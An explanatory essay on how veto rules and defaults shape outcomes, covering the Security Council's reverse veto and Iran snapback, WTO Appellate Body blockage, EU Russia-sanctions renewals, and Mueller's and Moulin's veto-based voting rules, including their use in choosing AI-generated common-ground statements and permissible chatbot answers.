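A veto protects the default, meaning whatever happens if members fail to agree, and this may differ from the status quo. The UN mission in Western Sahara ended in October 2026 because its mandate expired. The Security Council had failed to pass either of two drafts extending it, one of which Russia vetoed. People who draft a resolution can therefore decide in advance whom later vetoes will help by choosing the default.

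### Sanctions without an end date

The Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. Lifting or changing the embargo required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. In 1993 the lawyer David Caron called this power a *reverse veto*. The Middle East research group MERIP (1995) pointed out that the conditions for lifting the sanctions were ambiguous, so each permanent member could insist on its own reading of them.

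*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) cites the United States' use of its veto power to keep the Council from easing sanctions on Iraq. From 1996 the Council let Iraq sell oil to buy food, but only on terms the United States accepted. The Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown the Iraqi government.

The reverse veto can also stop the Council from acting. A permanent member with doubts about sanctions might accept them for a year, but veto them if it fears that another could keep them in force indefinitely. Caron suggested that a resolution could set its own rule for ending the measures it imposes, such as a vote by a large majority of the Council with no vetoes. That would have given the elected members more power, and the Council has not adopted it.

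### The Iran snapback

In 2015, Iran agreed with six other countries and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The governments most worried about cheating didn't want restoring the sanctions to depend on a future Security Council vote, which Russia or China could veto. Resolution 2231 therefore reversed the default, through a mechanism that became known as the *snapback*. Any country in the deal could notify the Council that another had seriously failed to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief. If it didn't, six earlier resolutions came back into force.

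Britain, France or the United States could restore sanctions by vetoing continued relief. Germany could also start the process, but it had no veto, so it would have needed one of those three to block the relief. The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but nearly all the other Council members held that it no longer had the right to.

Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process in August 2025. The snapback was due to expire in October, according to Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025), so they had to use it before then. They had offered to extend it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to international inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. They complained that Iran did not engage seriously, and the Iranian foreign minister replied that it had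 made good proposals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

South Korea held the Council's presidency that month, so it had to put forward the draft continuing the relief, as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the draft, nine members voted against it, and South Korea and Guyana abstained, according to United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*.

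The same views would have produced the opposite result under the Council's ordinary rule. If the draft had proposed imposing sanctions, the nine members that opposed the relief could have provided the nine votes required, but China and Russia could have vetoed it, and Iran would have kept the relief.

A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese draft that would have delayed the sanctions until April 2026 (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September, and Iran moved to suspend a new agreement with the inspectors. The snapback restored the sanctions over the objections of two permanent members, as its designers intended, but it did not secure Iran's cooperation.

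The restored sanctions have no end date, so Britain, France or the United States can now block their removal. Russia and China could end the panel that monitored the sanctions by vetoing its renewal, because its mandate had an end date.

Galbraith thought letting one country bring back the sanctions was worth the risk because the deal depended on it. For most resolutions, she recommended a stricter rule, such as requiring two permanent members to act together. A country that can end a resolution alone can threaten to do so to influence how others carry it out, which gives it much of the bargaining power of a holdout.

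### Opposite defaults at the World Trade Organization

When one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case and writes a report. The members then adopt the report unless all of them agree to reject it, a rule called *negative consensus*. The country that won would have to agree to the rejection, so adoption is practically automatic.

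A similar rule applies to setting up the panel. On 24 November 2026, the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the panel will be set up unless there is a consensus against it.

Appointing members of the Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel reports, takes ordinary consensus, so any one country can block an appointment. *Unappealable but not Unappealing* (Howse) describes how the first Trump administration blocked appointments as members' terms ended, and how the Biden administration left the policy in place. The European Union noted in *EU STATEMENTS MADE AT THE REGULAR DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING* (EEAS, 2026) that the WTO has not guaranteed a binding ruling with a right of appeal since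 11 December 2019.

The empty seats on the WTO's Appellate Body also undermine the rule on panel reports. WTO members can't adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so a country that loses can keep the report from ever taking effect by appealing to a body with no members. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that in February the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to fill the seats, and also appealed a ruling against some of its tax credits. By November it had blocked the proposal 102 times, and 132 members supported the proposal.

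One country's veto over appointments has thus let most losing countries block the rulings against them. The exceptions are disputes between members of a substitute arrangement, who have agreed to settle appeals by arbitration. Reversing the default at one stage of a procedure does little good if blockers can veto action at another stage.

The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it said that nobody had addressed its fundamental concerns. The complaint has some force because, under negative consensus, a ruling takes effect even if almost every member thinks it is wrong. But leaving the Appellate Body's seats empty blocks sound rulings along with bad ones. Members are now discussing whether to make panel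 reports final, which would stop members from appealing to an empty body.

### What each renewal can cost

European Union sanctions on Russia expire unless all 27 governments agree to renew them. For years the governments had to do this every six months. In June 2026, after a change of government in Hungary, they renewed one set for twelve months for the first time. ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) notes that the six-monthly votes had given critical governments opportunities for blackmail.

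A separate list of about 3,000 people and organisations came up for renewal that September. Slovakia wanted the Russian-Uzbek businessman Alisher Usmanov taken off it, and France supported the demand, according to Zoria's *EU sanctions rollover stalls over Russian oligarch Usmanov* (2026). Latvia strongly opposed removing names. Euronews reports in *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026) that ambassadors extended the list by one week on 14 September to allow more time for talks.

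EU members reached a deal on the day the sanctions list was due to lapse. Usmanov and another businessman, Mikhail Fridman, came off the list, and in return everyone else stayed on it for 36 months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026). Latvia abstained, which does not prevent a unanimous decision, and prepared its own national sanctions on the two men.

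Latvia also had a veto, but using it would have ended the sanctions on all 3,000, the outcome it least wanted. Governments that care less about a renewal can bargain harder over it, and their demands may have little to do with the measure. h.ua's *ЄС продовжив санкції проти Росії на 3 роки* (2026) cites a Reuters report that France linked Usmanov's removal to the possible release of French citizens held in Azerbaijan. It also notes that Fridman was pursuing a $16 billion claim against Luxembourg, which had reportedly wanted him off the list.

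Frequent expiry dates give governments more opportunities to demand concessions. Suppose each renewal carries a 5% chance that some government wins a concession. Over three years, the chance of at least one concession is 26% with six renewals and 5% with one. The real difference may be smaller, because a government can demand more for a three-year renewal than for a six-month one. Longer periods also give the EU fewer occasions to reconsider people it should not have listed. An expiry clause is therefore most useful when members doubt that a measure should continue, and most harmful when nearly all of them want to keep it.

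The EU abolished the renewal vote for its largest measure, the freeze it imposed on the Russian central bank's assets after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. European institutions hold about €210 billion of these assets. Hungary or Slovakia could have released the money by refusing a single renewal (The Moscow Times, 2025). The newspaper also described a proposal to let a qualified majority decide renewals, which would have kept the regular review without giving each government a veto.

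The governments went further in December 2025. The Council of the European Union's *COUNCIL REGULATION (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) bans transfers of the assets until Russia ends the war, pays Ukraine enough for reconstruction and no longer poses a serious risk to the European economy. The European Commission must review the ban by 31 December 2026 and every year after that, but the ban doesn't need a vote to continue.

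Ending the ban takes a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. One government could have ended the old freeze alone. Now any 13 can keep the assets frozen, and fewer can do so if they represent more than 35% of the population.

The EU normally needs unanimity for foreign policy, including sanctions. The Council instead used Article 122 of an EU treaty, which covers economic difficulties and needs only a qualified majority. The regulation's stated grounds are the war's damage to European growth and public finances, and the risk that Russia would spend the released money on prolonging the war. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) calls the decision a bold "legal workaround" that carries risks. Two weeks after the decision, *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argued that the measure was really foreign policy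 and exceeded the Council's powers under Article 122.

The objection matters even to supporters of the freeze, because if a majority can avoid a veto by describing foreign policy as economic policy, governments that depend on unanimity in other areas have less protection than they thought. Polish nobles similarly avoided the liberum veto by forming confederations, and Russia and Prussia later used the same device to ratify a partition of Poland.

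### One strike each

A group can also reduce the advantage of the status quo without changing the default, by giving each member a limited number of vetoes. The economist Dennis Mueller proposed one such rule, *voting by veto*, in 1978. Each member adds one proposal to a list that already includes the status quo. Then, in random order, each member strikes out one option. With *n* members there are *n* + 1 options and *n* strikes, so one option remains.

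Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla can share 12 but get nothing if they keep the status quo:

| Option | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann's proposal | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben's proposal | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Carla's proposal | 2 | 3 | 7 |

If everyone looks ahead, Ben's proposal wins in five of the six possible orders and Carla's wins in the other. Ann's never wins, because it is the worst of the three for both Ben and Carla. People therefore have a reason to propose something the others find acceptable. Nobody can hold out either. Ann, for example, can strike out one proposal but can't reject every division that gives her less than 8.

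Limiting each person to one strike also lets a group take advantage of someone outside it. Suppose Ann and Ben each propose taking all of Carla's property, with a trivial difference in how they divide it. Between them, they strike out the status quo and Carla's proposal. Carla can strike out only one of theirs, so the other wins, whereas a unanimity rule would have let her block both.

### The proportional veto

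In 1981, Hervé Moulin built on Mueller's idea by working out how many options a group of any size should be able to block. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) traces this history and lists later applications to siting wind farms, managing spent nuclear fuel and training AI models on data that stays with its separate owners.

With *n* voters and *m* options, Moulin's *proportional veto* lets a group of *t* voters block *mt*/*n* options, rounded up, minus one. If there are ten voters and twenty options, three voters can block 60/10 − 1 = 5 options:

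| Voters in the group | Options they can block out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 19 |

Subtracting one ensures that at least one option is left. Three voters can block 5 options and the other seven can block 13, so at least two remain even if the groups block entirely different options. Yudkowsky's scheme lacked this guarantee, because twenty minorities that each vetoed 5% of possible futures could rule out all of them. Under Moulin's rule, a twentieth of the people can block slightly less than a twentieth of the options.

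The *proportional veto core* is the set of options that no group can block. A group can block an option if its members all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. For a group with 30% of the voters, that share must be more than 70% of the full list.

Voters can find an option in the core by taking turns to strike out their least favourite of those remaining. Suppose ten voters strike out one option each from a list of eleven, leaving X. Three of the voters could block X only if there were at least eight options that all three preferred to it. But each of the three struck out an option while X was still available, so each liked that option less than X. The eight preferred options, the three these voters struck out and X itself would make at least twelve options, but there are only eleven. The three therefore can't block X, and similar arithmetic rules out a blocking group of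 any other size.

The proportional veto treats the status quo like any other option and still gives minorities some protection. Under an ordinary threshold of eight votes out of ten, three voters can block every change, but under a threshold of seven they can't block any. Under the proportional veto, the three can always avoid the five options they dislike most, if they agree on which five those are.

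How small a minority gets this protection depends on the number of options:

| Number of options | Smallest group out of 100 voters that can block one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 51 |
| 3 | 34 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 101 | 1 |

With only two options, the proportional veto is the same as simple majority rule. It therefore does not protect a minority in a yes-or-no vote on one proposal, which is where supermajority rules usually apply. A minority can also lose when it finds more options intolerable than it can block. If five of the twenty options would ruin one voter, that voter can block only one of them.

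The rule can also reject options that nearly everyone likes. Suppose ten friends are choosing among eleven restaurants. Nine friends like each of the first ten restaurants and one can't stand it, a different friend each time. All ten dislike the eleventh, but less than the one they can't stand. If each friend strikes out the restaurant they can't stand, only the eleventh is left.

### Common ground and consent for AI systems

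Two papers from 2026 apply the proportional veto to AI systems. One of them, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), starts from the Habermas machine, an AI system that helps a group discuss a political question. The machine drafts statements meant to express the group's shared view, and members rank the finalists. The Schulze method then determines the winner, but it can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. The paper proposes choosing from the proportional veto core instead, so that every sizeable subgroup can rule out the statements it finds worst.

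A language model can write endless statements, so nobody can rank them all. Chooi and colleagues' method draws a random sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a random person to strike out their least favourite until one statement is left. They proved that the sample size needed depends on how close to the core the result has to be, not on the size of the population. Cutting the permitted error to a tenth takes roughly a hundred times as many statements and strikes.

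Several voting methods were tested on 100 simulated people, each a language model playing a different character, and 100 statements on each topic. The methods were given only 20 people and 20 statements at a time. The table shows the average result for abortion, the topic where the methods differed most. An error of zero means that no group could block the chosen statement. A larger error is the number of percentage points by which some group's claim to block the statement exceeded the required level.

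| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Striking out in proportion | 0.08 points |
| Schulze | 1.1 points |
| Random choice | 6.1 points |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 8.7 points |

Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random, because one group's favourite statement may be strongly disliked by another. The striking method was bound to do well, because the test measures the property it was designed to have. It also did well with only a fifth of the people and statements, which is a more useful finding. Real people might rank the statements differently, although the methods performed in the same order on existing datasets of real preferences.

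Chooi and colleagues also had a language model write the common-ground statement. This worked fairly well for a mixed population. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, a model given only the topic had an average error of 28 points on abortion. Adding a description of the voters reduced the error to 11 points, compared with 0.13 for the striking method. A compromise written by a model may therefore suit the general public much better than the particular group voting.

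The result also depends on who writes the statements. A minority that makes up 10% of the voters can block every insult if 1% of the statements insult them, but only about a third of the insults if 30% do. Coherent extrapolated volition has the same problem, because someone must decide how to measure a share of the possible futures before a minority can veto it. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the statements must come from a source that voters broadly accept. They suggest picking a voter at random and having the model write from that person's point of view, which makes the share of insulting statements depend more closely on how many people hold such views.

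In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options society should permit, rather than which single option should win. The options might be the answers a chatbot may give or the manoeuvres a self-driving car may make. People rank the options and also mark the ones they find acceptable. In the paper's version of the proportional veto, nobody can help block an option they have marked as acceptable.

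The proportional veto has been tested on five sets of data. One covered 319 ethical questions, each with four AI-written answers that people had ranked and could flag as unacceptable. On 52 of the questions, the rule permitted an answer that fewer than half the people accepted. It did much worse on nine election surveys, where the least popular candidate it permitted typically had the approval of 4% of voters. A proportional veto can fail to block an option that many people reject if they don't all rank it near the bottom.

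Requiring majority approval causes the opposite problem. On 50 of the 319 questions, it permitted an answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional rule. Dong and colleagues therefore propose the *approval-weighted veto core*, which compares the number of objectors with the number of people who accept the option, not with the whole population. The fewer people accept an option, the easier it is to block:

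| Share of people objecting | Share of options they can always block: proportional | Approval-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Under this rule, small minorities have about the same power as before, but half the population can block anything it rejects. In all five datasets, every option the rule permitted had the approval of at least half the voters.

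However, the rule may permit nothing. Moulin had shown that a rule that always leaves an option can't give a group more than a proportional veto. In the restaurant example, the approval-weighted rule excludes all eleven places, because one strong objection is enough to block each of the first ten and nobody accepts the last. Someone then has to decide what happens instead, so the default matters again. For a chatbot, the obvious default is to refuse to answer, but some people will object to that too. Dong and colleagues also assume that people report their views honestly, although someone could gain blocking power by marking tolerable answers as unacceptable.

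*The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) extends the proportional veto to ballots where people only mark what they approve of, and *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends it to elections with several winners.

### Vetoes that only delay

A group can also let others override a veto or wait it out. The United States Congress can override the president with a two-thirds vote in each house, so a bill the president opposes needs more votes than one the president accepts. Under a delaying veto, supporters have to keep their majority for longer, but they don't need extra votes.

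Britain's unelected House of Lords could veto any bill until 1911. After it rejected the 1909 budget, the government obtained the king's promise to appoint enough new members to outvote its opponents there. Under this threat, the Lords voted 131 to 114 to give up their veto over most bills. The Parliament Act 1911 let these bills become law without the Lords' consent if the elected House of Commons passed them in three successive sessions over at least two years. The Lords kept a full veto over bills to extend a parliament beyond five years, so that a Commons majority could not avoid the voters by postponing elections on its own.

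Seven acts became law in this way between 1911 and 2004:

| Year | Act | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Government of Ireland Act | It never took effect |
| 1914 | Welsh Church Act | The Church in Wales lost its official status in 1920 |
| 1949 | Parliament Act | The delay fell from two years to one |
| 1991 | War Crimes Act | It led to one conviction |
| 1999 | European Parliamentary Elections Act | Britain adopted proportional representation for these elections |
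| 2000 | Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act | The age of consent became the same for gay and straight people |
| 2004 | Hunting Act | Hunting foxes with packs of dogs became illegal in England and Wales |

The number is small partly because the Lords usually give way or settle for amendments when they know the Commons can win. The list doesn't include bills that ministers changed to avoid a delay, just as a count of Security Council vetoes doesn't include hidden ones.

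Someone who can only delay a decision can demand much less in return for consent than someone who can block it. Suppose a project would bring in 10 a year for twenty years. A holdout with a full veto could demand up to 200, but one who could only delay the project by a year could demand no more than 10. The holdout can demand much more when an election is near, because a government that loses power during the delay also loses its bill. This was one reason the Labour government shortened the House of Lords' power of delay in 1949.

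Delay can also do permanent harm. The Commons first passed the bill for Irish self-government in January 1913, but it didn't become law until September 1914. In the meantime, its opponents in Ulster organised a private army and smuggled in rifles, and its supporters formed their own force. Parliament then suspended the act because of the First World War. Ulster's opposition was already strong before the Lords rejected the bill, so faster passage might have brought the conflict forward instead of preventing it.

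The 1949 act became law without the Lords' consent, under the 1911 procedure that it amended. The Commons could therefore weaken the Lords' veto further by waiting out the existing one. The liberum veto could not be weakened this way, and neither can the veto in the Security Council. Supporters of hunting later argued in court that this use of the 1911 procedure was invalid. Britain's highest court rejected the argument in 2005, but several of its judges indicated that the Commons could not use the same method to remove the Lords' veto over bills to postpone elections.
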